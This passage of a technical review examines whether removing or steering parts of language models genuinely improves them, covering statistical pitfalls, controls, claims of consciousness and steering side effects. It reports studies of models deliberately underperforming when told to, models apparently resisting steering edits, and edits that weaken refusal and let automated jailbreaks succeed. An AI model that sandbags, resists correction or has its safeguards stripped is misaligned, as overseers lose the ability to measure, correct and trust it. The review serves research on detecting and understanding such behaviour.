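The same features had a clearer effect on what Llama said about itself. Berg and colleagues told it to focus on its own focus and to keep feeding its output back into its input, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious. It said yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified. The unedited model said yes 30% of the time, but that figure probably comes from only ten answers, since all their rates for individual features are multiples of 10%. Even so, the rise to 96% is too large to be chance, though chance might explain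 the fall to 16%.

Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be role-playing when it *denies* having experiences, though they don't claim that it is conscious. They argue that if its claims to have experiences were an act, suppressing role-play should have made them rarer. They also cite the TruthfulQA result as a sign that the features control honesty in general, but that argument depends on the missing baseline.

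Another possible explanation is that developers train models to deny being conscious and suppression weakens this training. Berg and colleagues checked whether suppression also made the model produce violent, sexual or other discouraged content. It didn't, with average ratings between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is evidence that suppression doesn't weaken the model's training in general, but it could still have weakened the trained denial.

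In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) suggest that the features may instead track compliance with later training, and that suppressing them may give the model a new belief rather than reveal a hidden one. They trained probes on questions with known answers, including cases where they had told the model to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. On questions about its own consciousness, Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.23, and the probe estimated a 0.21 probability that "yes" was true. The probe therefore gave no sign that the denials were lies. But Kaiser and Enderby didn't use the self-focus prompt, and they also suggest that the prompt may be needed to produce the states a model then reports. Berg and colleagues' Llama didn't claim experiences without it either, so both results can be right.

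*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that models copy the way people describe themselves in the training text, without representing this as a performance. That would explain why models still make the claims when researchers suppress role-play, but not why they make them more often.

The edit might also have made the model more inclined to say "yes". *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines a different introspection experiment, finds that steering can shift a model's preference between "yes" and "no". A general shift towards "yes" could explain Berg and colleagues' results even though the model never claimed experiences after their control prompts, with or without suppression. On the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, going from 30% to 96% is a rise of about 4. If a control prompt started at −8, the same rise would take it to −4, or a 2% chance of "yes", which would probably not show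 up in 20 trials. Reversing the question, so that answering "no" means claiming experience, would help to show whether such a shift occurred.

### Evidence that a model was withholding an answer

The noise experiments are convincing where they can show that the answer was available all along. The same checks apply to any claim of suppressed knowledge:

| Check | Deliberate underperformance | Deception features on TruthfulQA |
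|---|---|---|
| Can the model give the answer some other way? | Yes, with an ordinary prompt or the password | Not shown |
| Does the edited model beat the unedited one? | Yes | No unedited score |
| Do gains appear only where the model has the answer? | Mostly unknown, as the results are totals | Not shown |
| Do models with nothing to hide fail to gain? | Largely in the 2024 study, less so in 2025 | Not shown |

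The third check requires results for individual questions. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly with an ordinary prompt, but only 200 of those when told to underperform. If an edit recovers withheld answers, the new correct answers should come from the 400 questions the model stopped answering correctly. If they come equally often from the 400 it got wrong with the ordinary prompt, the edit is probably changing how the model guesses or phrases its answers.

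GPT-J passes the first check in the experiments with false demonstrations, because it could classify many of the same texts when the examples had correct labels. The result is less certain for the rare facts that LASER recovered, because nobody systematically tested whether other prompts would elicit them from the intact model.

Researchers could apply these checks to Berg and colleagues' features by suppressing them while Llama 3.3 70B is instructed to fail WMDP. The LessWrong post reports both baselines, 15.6% and 58.6%, and identifies a feature in the same model labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". If accuracy rose well above the 25% expected from guessing, and suppressing random features produced no such rise, this would show that suppression can recover answers the model is withholding. Claims of experience can't be tested this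 way because there is no answer key for them.

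## How to tell which explanation fits an improvement

When a model withholds an answer that researchers know it can produce, they can compare that answer with its actual output. Most removals don't allow this comparison. To explain why the score rose, researchers then have to rely on how they chose the part to remove, what else changed and which controls they ran. The table compares the nine groups of experiments on these points.

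| Part removed | How researchers chose it | What improved | What got worse | Main checks | Best-fitting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pieces of late feed-forward weights | Best score in a search | Recall of rare facts | Text prediction, slightly | Held-out questions | Task conflict, some suppressed knowledge, artefacts on some two-choice tests |
| Up to three attention heads | Best score in a search | Four benchmarks | Not measured | Held-out questions | Undecided, task conflict plausible |
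| Heads that copy wrong labels | What they attend to in a toy task | Accuracy after misleading examples | Accuracy after correct examples, slightly | Random heads, other datasets | Suppressed knowledge, perhaps task conflict |
| Gender features | Human judgement of meaning | Accuracy on people who break the stereotype | Accuracy on people who fit it | Random features, balanced test set | Learned bias |
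| Hallucination neurons | Regression on right and wrong answers | Resistance to false premises and pressure | Accuracy, slightly, in one re-test | Random neurons, in re-tests | Criterion shift or task conflict |
| Language directions | Differences between languages' averages | Mathematics scores | Use of the requested language, in a re-test | English prompts, joint accuracy | Measurement artefact, at least in part |
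| Direction for needless refusals | Difference between two averages | Answers to harmless requests | General knowledge, slightly | Harmful requests | Learned bias |
| Direction for a fine-tuned trait | Difference between two averages | Fewer misaligned answers | Coherence, after removal at every layer | Random directions | Learned bias |
| Whatever random noise disrupts | Best score over many noise levels | Scores of models told to fail | Unclear | Ordinary models, same search | Suppressed knowledge |

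In the first two rows, researchers picked the parts because removing them raised a score, so we can infer little about the cause from the rise itself. The explanations are best supported for gender features, fine-tuned traits and withheld answers, where researchers had created the fault themselves.

### The best of many useless removals

Suppose a model has 576 attention heads, as do two of the models Nguyen and colleagues tested, and none of them matters for a test of 200 questions. Removing a head still disturbs the model a little. Say it flips 20 of the 200 answers, and each flip is equally likely to be from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The net change in correct answers is then the sum of 20 coin tosses worth +1 or −1, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 answers.

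Removing a given head has only a 0.13% chance of producing a net gain of 14 or more correct answers, because at least 17 of the 20 flips would have to be gains. With 576 heads, the chance that at least one removal does this is about 52%. A researcher who tries them all will typically find a head whose removal seems to raise accuracy by about 7 points, but the expected gain on new questions is zero.

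More generally, if each of $m$ useless removals flips a share $f$ of $n$ answers, the best one will appear to gain about

$$k_m \sqrt{f/n}$$

where $k_m$ is the expected largest of $m$ draws from a standard normal curve, about 3.1 for 576 draws. With 2,000 questions instead of 200, the same luck is worth about 2.2 points. That is close to most of the gains that Nguyen and colleagues found on BoolQ and HellaSwag, so those gains would mean little if they came from the questions used in the search. They came from held-out questions.

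Searching for combinations of heads makes the problem worse. In the 200-question example, removing the three heads that look best by chance, one at a time, would typically seem to gain about 14, 12 and 12 correct answers. If these gains added up, removing all three together would seem to raise accuracy by about 19 points.

### New questions of the same kind

Testing on a held-out set removes this luck, provided that researchers choose the edit first. If they try twenty edits on the held-out set and report the best, they have used that set to choose the edit.

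A held-out set can't remove the effect of anything its questions share with the ones used in the search. Nguyen and colleagues' largest gain, 13.1 points, was on arithmetic. That benchmark has no separate test set with official answers, so they drew both the search and test questions from one pool of 20,000. If removing the heads only made SmolLM3 write its answers in a form the scorer can parse more easily, the gain would appear on every sample from that pool.

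The same goes for the most accurate language edit in Punglia and colleagues' tests, which would probably lead the model to answer in the wrong language on any set of translated problems. Scoring a held-out set only on the final number would not reveal this.

To catch effects like these, researchers have to change the test while still measuring the same ability. They could write the sums in words, reorder the options, or use a different prompt. They could also report how many answers changed from right to wrong after the removal. Nguyen and colleagues' search already counts these answers and uses the count to rank sets of heads with equal gains, but they report only the net change.

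### Better judgement or a moved threshold

Criterion shifts survive a held-out set for the same reason. Suppose a model reads equal numbers of true and false statements and flags the ones it thinks are false. Two edits raise its accuracy by the same amount:

| Model | False statements flagged (hits) | True statements flagged (false alarms) | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.9% | 2.3% | 64.3% | 1.50 | 1.25 |
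| Edit that moves the threshold | 77.3% | 22.7% | 77.3% | 1.50 | 0 |
| Edit that improves judgement | 56.9% | 2.3% | 77.3% | 2.17 | 0.91 |

The first edit makes the model more likely to flag both true and false statements, but it doesn't change $d'$, the model's ability to tell them apart. Accuracy improves only because the intact model's threshold for flagging was too high. Lowering the threshold by the same amount again would bring accuracy back down to 64.3%.

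Changing the share of false statements also distinguishes the two edits. If only 5% of the statements were false, the intact model would be right 94.4% of the time. The edit that moves the threshold would lower this to 77.3%, and the edit that improves judgement would raise it to 95.7%.

Zhou's experiment on earthquake damage is a good example because it includes more controls than most. Zhou built the fear direction from photographs of frightening and neutral scenes, after filtering out pictures of rubble, disasters and damaged buildings, so the direction should not simply represent damage. Adding the direction moved the criterion $c$ from 1.354 to −0.161, so the model needed far less evidence to call a building unsafe.

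The accompanying fall in $d'$, from 1.521 to 1.028, is much less certain. The intact model raised no false alarms, and the formula for $d'$ gives infinity when a rate is exactly zero. Zhou therefore used a standard correction, which adds half a case to each count:

$$H = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{unsafe buildings} + 1}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{\text{other buildings} + 1}$$

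If the intact model had raised one false alarm among the 28 other buildings, its $d'$ would have been 1.03, and there would be no fall. The criterion would still have moved by about 1.3. So the data show a large criterion shift and no sign of better judgement, but they can't show that judgement got worse.

Zhou also compared the two models when they flagged the same number of cases, which would be a useful check for other edits. The steered model called 38 buildings unsafe, so Zhou lowered the intact model's threshold until it also called 38 unsafe. The published figures imply that the intact model then got 25 of the 38 right, compared with 28 for the steered model. A difference of three buildings could easily be chance. But moving the threshold alone had reduced the intact model's $d'$ from 1.521 to 0.529, although its evidence hadn't changed. In theory, moving the threshold leaves $d'$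 constant only if the evidence for both kinds of case follows normal curves of equal width. Comparing models that flag the same number of cases doesn't depend on that assumption.

Different changes inside a model can produce the same criterion shift in its answers. Zhou's model first writes a report on the photographs and then classifies the building from the report. Steering only the first step produced 94.4% of the increase in unsafe buildings flagged, and steering only the second produced 5.6%. The increase therefore came mostly from changes in the reports rather than from a lower threshold for calling a building unsafe. The reports did not change in an obvious way. Adding fear and subtracting it both made the reported damage more severe on average, but subtracting it stopped the model from calling any building unsafe.

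### Choosing a fair control

A control should match the real removal in everything except the property that researchers think matters. Before turning to buildings, Zhou looked for neurons that the model uses to recognise frightening scenes and switched off the 256 best candidates. The share of frightening scenes recognised fell by 12.9 points. Zhou compared this with four kinds of control, each repeated 20 times:

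| Neurons switched off | What the control tests | Upper end of the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same number | Whether any 256 neurons would do | 1.4 points |
| Random, same number in each layer | Whether location is enough | 2.2 points |
| Others with similar average activity | Whether the strength of the lost signal is enough | 2.2 points |
| Chosen by the same search after shuffling the labels | Whether the search would find something anyway | 5.0 points |

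The last control is the most demanding because a search with meaningless labels can still pick neurons that happen to matter. Its range of results extends more than three times as far as the range for random neurons, so a researcher who compared the neurons chosen with the real labels only to random ones would overestimate how unusual they were.

The chosen neurons beat all four controls but played almost no part in judging buildings. Switching them off changed the number of unsafe buildings the model flagged by only one out of 37. A part can matter for the task researchers used to find it but not for the one they want to improve.

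Sometimes no fair control exists. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) replaced the outputs of 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads with their averages, which destroyed 97.1% of the model's ability to predict repeated blocks of text. Doing the same to 443 of the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%, but this control didn't match the number of heads chosen in each layer. A second control that did match destroyed 90.5%. However, the chosen set contained more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so the second control had to reuse some of them, and 222 of its 443 heads were also in the chosen set. Neither control therefore shows how much the effect depends on which layers the heads are in.

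When researchers add or subtract a vector, the control vector should have the same length (or norm), since a longer vector disturbs the model more. Projection needs a different kind of control, because a random direction in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation contains, on average, only 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length. Projecting it out removes almost nothing, so almost any meaningful direction will seem important by comparison. A direction along which activations vary a lot is a stricter control. Punglia and colleagues compared their language directions with both kinds of control, and found a clear difference only with the random directions.

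Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied autoencoder features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after writing out its reasoning. Switching off these shared features made the answer much less probable. Switching off the same number of features that were active only in the direct answer had almost no effect, even when the total change to the activation had the same length. However, switching off the most active features, shared or not, had a slightly larger effect than switching off the shared ones, so the shared features may largely be the most active ones.

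### How the replacement value changes the ranking

The choice between zeroing a part and replacing its output with an average (mean ablation) can determine which parts look harmful. In an invented example, head A adds between 0.7 and 0.9 to the score for "yes" on every question in a yes-or-no test, while head B adds 0.5 on half of the questions and subtracts 0.5 on the others. Zeroing head A changes the score by about 0.8, but mean ablation changes it by at most 0.1. For head B, either method changes the score by 0.5. Head A therefore ranks as more important under zeroing, and head B under mean ablation.

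Li and Janson measured such disagreements in GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. Their reference method replaced a part's output with what the part produces when the sentence contains different names, so that little else changes. The ranking of parts by zeroing had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking by this reference, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation. Their own method, optimal ablation, reached 0.907. It replaces the output of a part $A$ with the constant

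$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\; \text{loss}\bigl(\text{model's output on } x \text{ with } A \text{ set to } a,\;\; \text{intact output on } x\bigr)$$

By this measure, no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best single value. The damage from a random replacement is the average over the values it might take, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

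The loss here is the distance from the intact model's predictions, which suits a study of what a part normally does. In a study of improvements, every corrected mistake would register as damage. Researchers could instead look for the constant that produces the most right answers, but that would train the model slightly. The constant might push the model towards "yes" in a way the head never did, and the gain would then come from the replacement, not the removal.

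Comparing zeroing with mean ablation can also reveal a criterion shift. If zeroing head A raises accuracy but replacing its output with the average does not, the gain came from removing a constant push towards "yes". Nguyen and colleagues zeroed their heads, so repeating their BoolQ test with mean ablation would help show whether those gains came from a criterion shift. Self-repair by later heads can make any such comparison harder to interpret.

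### What a changed answer says about the computation

Even a well-controlled effect can have several meanings. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, distinguish three levels of interpretation, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Interpretation | Test |
|---|---|
| The edit changes the output directly | Apply it at the final output step and see whether the answer changes |
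| The edit influences later computation | Apply it before later layers and see whether behaviour changes |
| The edit changes a value the model computes from | Write in a new value, vary the next operation, and see whether each result follows from the new value |

To show what passing the last test looks like, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of that bit at one point and left the written text alone. The next state followed from the altered bit 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another. Equivalent edits in random directions had this effect about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the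 edit had not simply inserted a fixed answer.

The next experiments used two ordinary steering vectors, one that made Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense and one that made Llama-3.1-8B translate English into Spanish. The results suggest that these vectors don't work by recreating the activation that the model naturally has when it does the task. If they did, copying that activation into the same layer should also work, and so should adding the vector at the size of the natural change. Each of these produced less than 2% of the effect of copying the natural activations into all the later layers. At the strengths that did work, the vectors produced 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change.

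Control vectors of the same length as the translation vector gave different results in the two models. In Llama, none had nearly as large an effect as the translation vector. In Qwen, a vector for a different task produced 67% of the reference effect, compared with 54% for the translation vector and 18% for a random direction. If the random direction had been the only control, the translation vector in Qwen would have looked specific to its task.

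Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there. The problem of size also applies mainly to adding and subtracting vectors, since projection can't push a model 77 times further than usual.

The distinction between levels still matters for removals, because nearly all the experiments in the first table show only an influence on later computation. To show that an edit removes a model's belief that it is being tested, for example, researchers would have to identify several behaviours that depend on the belief and check that each changes as it would if the model no longer held the belief.

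### Predictions that could fail

If the removed part carried a learned bias, removing it should help most in cases where the bias favours the wrong answer. Marks and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment. An equal improvement for men and women in both professions would have counted against their explanation. The bias should also depend on the training data. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a small model, one on skewed data and one on balanced data, and searching each for the same kind of part. Removing that part should help only the copy trained on skewed data.

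If the removed part was suppressing knowledge, the intact model should already be able to give the newly correct answers when asked in another way. A stricter test would be to teach invented facts to one copy of a model but not to another, then remove the same part from both. Only the copy that learned the facts should improve on questions about them. If both improve equally, the removal is changing how the model guesses.

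If task conflict explains an improvement, researchers should be able to predict which inputs the model will handle worse after the removal. Finding harm afterwards proves little, because most removals harm something. GPT-2's head 10.7 lowers the score of words that have already appeared, so removing it should help where the right word is a repetition and hurt where repeating a word would be a mistake. The "Mary" and "Adobe" examples fit this prediction. Nobody has yet made such a prediction for the heads that lower SmolLM3's arithmetic score. Once someone works out what those heads do, they can remove them and test the model on tasks that need that function. Task conflict is the wrong explanation if this does no more harm than removing matched random heads.

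If an improvement is a measurement artefact, it should disappear when researchers change only the scoring. Sharma and colleagues' improvement in factual recall persisted on the Wikidata questions, which allowed longer answers, but the improvement from the most accurate language edit disappeared when it was scored on joint accuracy. To test for a criterion shift, researchers can adjust the intact model's threshold until it flags as many cases as the edited model. If the shift explains the whole improvement, the two models should then be equally accurate. If the edited model is still right more often, over enough cases to rule out chance, the removal has improved its ability to tell which cases to flag.

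## Whether removal makes a dependable correction

An experiment can show that part of a model causes a behaviour without showing that the part should be removed when the model is used. Deleting gender features improved Marks and colleagues' classifier, for example, but could easily harm a model that writes text. Before using an edited model, a developer has to know how well it handles all the kinds of input it will receive, and whether a prompt or a little more training would work better.

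### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J knew to test whether finding where a model stores a fact tells a developer where to change it. To locate a fact, they added noise to the tokens that named its subject, such as "Paris", which stopped the model from completing the prompt correctly. They then restored the original feed-forward outputs, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Finally, they edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

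Knowing where a fact seemed to be stored barely helped predict where an edit would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, edits worked slightly worse on facts that seemed to be stored there (a correlation of −0.13).

The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because edits succeeded almost completely in every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from that one layer, which left little for location to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, the goal closest to removal. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and location added at most 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts by zeroing activations led to the same conclusion.

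Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to store it. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong edit in one layer can override what the others added. Removals may work the same way. Even if GPT-J's false induction heads do copy the wrong labels, a change somewhere else might correct the answers with less damage.

### Effects that reverse from one input to the next

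Steering can improve a model's behaviour on average while making it worse on many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in some datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), explains that this was partly due to the models' preference for certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the data used to create the vectors was balanced. It also notes that most behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2 7B were hard to steer in Qwen 14B too.

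Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. All seven kinds had the intended effect on average, but they often had the opposite effect on individual examples. Steering worked better when the activation differences used to build a vector pointed in similar directions, and a developer can check this before using the vector.

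These studies added vectors, but removing parts can be just as inconsistent. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 whole attention layers from five models, starting with the layers that changed their input least. Two of their eight tests ask, in nearly the same words, whether a piece of text from a film review is positive or negative. These are the accuracies in per cent before and after removing one layer:

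| Model | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.3 → 78.0 | 49.4 → 49.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.8 → 77.7 | 68.9 → 79.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.8 → 81.1 | 77.6 → 81.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.3 → 87.3 | 91.9 → 90.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.1 → 86.0 | 89.9 → 89.9 |

A developer who tested only on Rotten Tomatoes would make the edit in Llama 2 but not in Mistral, and one who tested only on SST-2 would do the reverse. Since each test has only two answers, removing a layer more likely shifted Mistral's criterion for choosing between them than made it both worse and better at understanding film reviews. Llama 2 scored exactly 49.1% on SST-2 at nearly every level of removal, as it would if it gave every sentence the same label.

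### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared several ways of making two Gemma 2 models work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. They used 500 concepts. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$), and the overall score was

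$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

or zero if any rating was zero. Prompting averaged 0.894 and three kinds of fine-tuning averaged between 0.615 and 0.741. Adding a difference in average activations scored 0.239, and adding a sparse autoencoder feature scored 0.165.

Better methods have since narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select and name autoencoder features. Their method scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, though LoRA was well behind prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, noticed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern, so they trained a method to imitate it, which compared well with prompting on AxBench.

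*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) then tested that method and 22 others on a much wider set of measures, including general knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to harmful requests. The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 2B. All figures are changes on a scale from 0 to 2, and the last column averages the results for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

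| Method | Gain in expressing the concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Steering that imitates a prompt | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The steering method that imitates a prompt expressed the concept most strongly, but its answers strayed much further from the question. In both Gemma models, no steering method expressed the concept better than prompting without also causing larger side effects, judged by an equally weighted average of eleven measures. A developer who cares mainly about one of those measures might choose differently. Steering also has the advantage of adjustable strength, which a prompt lacks.

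The result also depends on which behaviour a developer wants to change. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering could match or beat prompting on the broadest behaviours but fell further behind prompting as the requested behaviour became more specific.

These benchmarks all test whether a method can make a model add something, which suits prompting. They are weaker evidence about removals, because a prompt can more easily get a model to mention a bridge than stop its attention heads from causing errors. Still, the few direct comparisons for removals also favour simple methods. English examples in the prompt usually raised mathematics scores more than the language edit did, and a little corrective training almost eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment.

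### Safety lost through edits made for other reasons

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured what else changes when researchers steer a model to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. They tested three models with five methods, two of which remove a direction instead of adding one. If $y_d$ is the score on test $d$ before the edit and $y'_d$ the score after it, their measure of side effects over $n$ untargeted tests is

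$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

Squaring the changes makes an unintended improvement count as much as an unintended loss, so a high value means an edit is unpredictable, not necessarily harmful.

Reasoning scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed most of the side effects. The largest were in social behaviour, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation. Suppressing refusal made both worse. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right.

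*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes edits with ordinary commercial aims. One vector made three chat models more willing to answer harmless requests. It cut refusals of 100 harmless prompts from 18 to 1 in Gemma 7B, but only from 9 to 6 in Llama 2 7B. Another vector, meant to make the models write valid JSON (a data format), raised the share of valid output by 6 to 13 percentage points.

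Both vectors also made the models easier to misuse. Xiong and colleagues ran automated attacks that keep rewording a harmful request until the model answers. In some cases, these attacks succeeded nearly 99% of the time. That is unsurprising for the compliance vector, which is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. The JSON result is more worrying because the format has nothing to do with safety. Xiong and colleagues think the vectors change how a response begins. A model that starts by opening a JSON object has already passed the point where it would normally write "I can't help with that".

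### Confidence and explanations

Accuracy can also rise while a model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right. Tropeano and colleagues measured this by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. In Llama 2, the removal that raised accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes from 62.3% to 78.0% also raised the calibration error from 0.080 to 0.192. Removing more layers tended to worsen calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and test.

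The calibration error in the Llama 2 result probably reflects too little confidence, which is usually safer than too much. With one, four and six layers removed, accuracy was 78.0%, 71.4% and 66.2%, and the calibration error was 0.192, 0.104 and 0.053. Subtracting the error from the accuracy gives about 0.6 each time, which is what we would expect if the model's average confidence stayed near 60% while its accuracy fell. If so, rescaling the probabilities could remove much of the error.

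The same removal made explanations of the model's answers less reliable by one measure but more reliable by another. Tropeano and colleagues used LIME, a standard tool, to pick out the words that seemed to matter most to each answer. Deleting those words lowered the intact model's confidence by an average of 0.092 but the edited model's by only 0.046, so the chosen words mattered less after the removal. Keeping only the chosen words also lowered the edited model's confidence less than the intact model's, which counts in favour of the edited model's explanations. Both changes could happen because the edited model's confidence depends less on the text, so this result is weaker evidence of hidden harm than the calibration result.

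### Models that correct themselves while steered

A model may also counteract an edit while it is answering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain things and strengthened an unrelated autoencoder feature while the model wrote. In one case, they asked about probability and strengthened a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, even though the feature was still being strengthened.

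The model restarted and improved its answer like this in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. It never restarted in 7,892 responses without steering, and four smaller models corrected themselves less than 1% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues then zeroed 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic responses. The rate fell to 2.8%, a drop of nearly three standard errors, while zeroing random features did not reduce restarts. The 26 features seem to contribute to self-correction, but almost three-quarters of it remained without them.

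Much of the steered model's self-correction is probably an ordinary reaction to off-topic text, since the unsteered model corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time when given an off-topic opening to continue. Telling the steered model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 14.8%, so an innocent instruction from a user could change how well an edit keeps working.

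McKenzie and colleagues warn that models might resist useful edits too. Their experiments don't test this, since the steering always pulled the model away from the question. A model is probably less likely to resist an edit that improves its answer.

### When an edit pays for itself

Suppose a developer removes heads from SmolLM3 and gains 13.1 points on arithmetic, as Nguyen and colleagues did, but loses 2 points on everything else. The 2-point loss is an assumption, because they didn't measure it. If arithmetic makes up a share $p$ of what people ask, the change in overall accuracy is

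$$13.1\,p - 2\,(1-p)$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above $2/15.1$, or about 13%. If 5% of questions are arithmetic, the edit lowers overall accuracy by 1.2 points. If 30% are, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed loss. It would be about 4% for a loss of half a point and about 28% for a loss of 5 points.

Switching the edit on only for arithmetic changes the result. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of arithmetic questions and wrongly switches the edit on for 5% of the others. The change is then

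$$0.9 \times 13.1\,p - 0.05 \times 2\,(1-p)$$

which is positive whenever arithmetic makes up more than about 0.8% of use. With a perfect detector, any amount of arithmetic would be enough. This assumes that the edit helps and harms the questions the detector selects as much as it does the rest.

Both formulas treat all mistakes as equally bad, although one harmful answer could outweigh many correct sums. Even an edit that does more good than harm overall may be a poor choice if the developer could give the model a calculator instead.

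### Permanent edits, detectors and training data

A permanent edit is the simplest way to use a finding that removal helps. It need not make the model slower, and a user can't override it with an argument, as they might an instruction in a prompt. It makes most sense for a model with one narrow job, such as sorting biographies, because the developer can test nearly everything the model will do. In a general assistant, the edit also affects inputs nobody thought to test. Later changes to the model can also undermine the edit, so the developer would have to repeat the tests after every update.

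Using a detector to decide when to apply an edit limits the side effects if the target is easy to recognise. Siu and colleagues applied edits only when a prompt's activations were similar enough to a reference vector. When the aim was to suppress refusal, this kept the full effect of their strongest edits with much smaller side effects. It worked badly for bias because the prompts looked too much like ordinary requests, so the detector applied the edit when it shouldn't have. Even with the detector, one edit meant to reduce hallucination made Llama 3.1 8B more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests. Arithmetic is probably a good candidate for this method, since it is easy to spot and a false alarm does little harm. Harmful requests are a bad candidate because people can disguise them.

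The developer can also leave the model's parts in place and use the finding to improve the training data. This is the best option for a task conflict, because training can teach the model when a head's contribution is useful, while deletion removes it on every input. The finding can also guide the training method, as when researchers add a persona vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring a trait.

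Retraining is difficult because knowing which head causes a mistake doesn't reveal which training examples produced it, and a user of someone else's model may have no access to the data. It also has side effects. In Yang and colleagues' tests on 13 concepts, full fine-tuning reduced the relevance of English answers by 0.68, about six times as much as prompting did. Xiong and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so a retrained model needs the same checks as an edited one.
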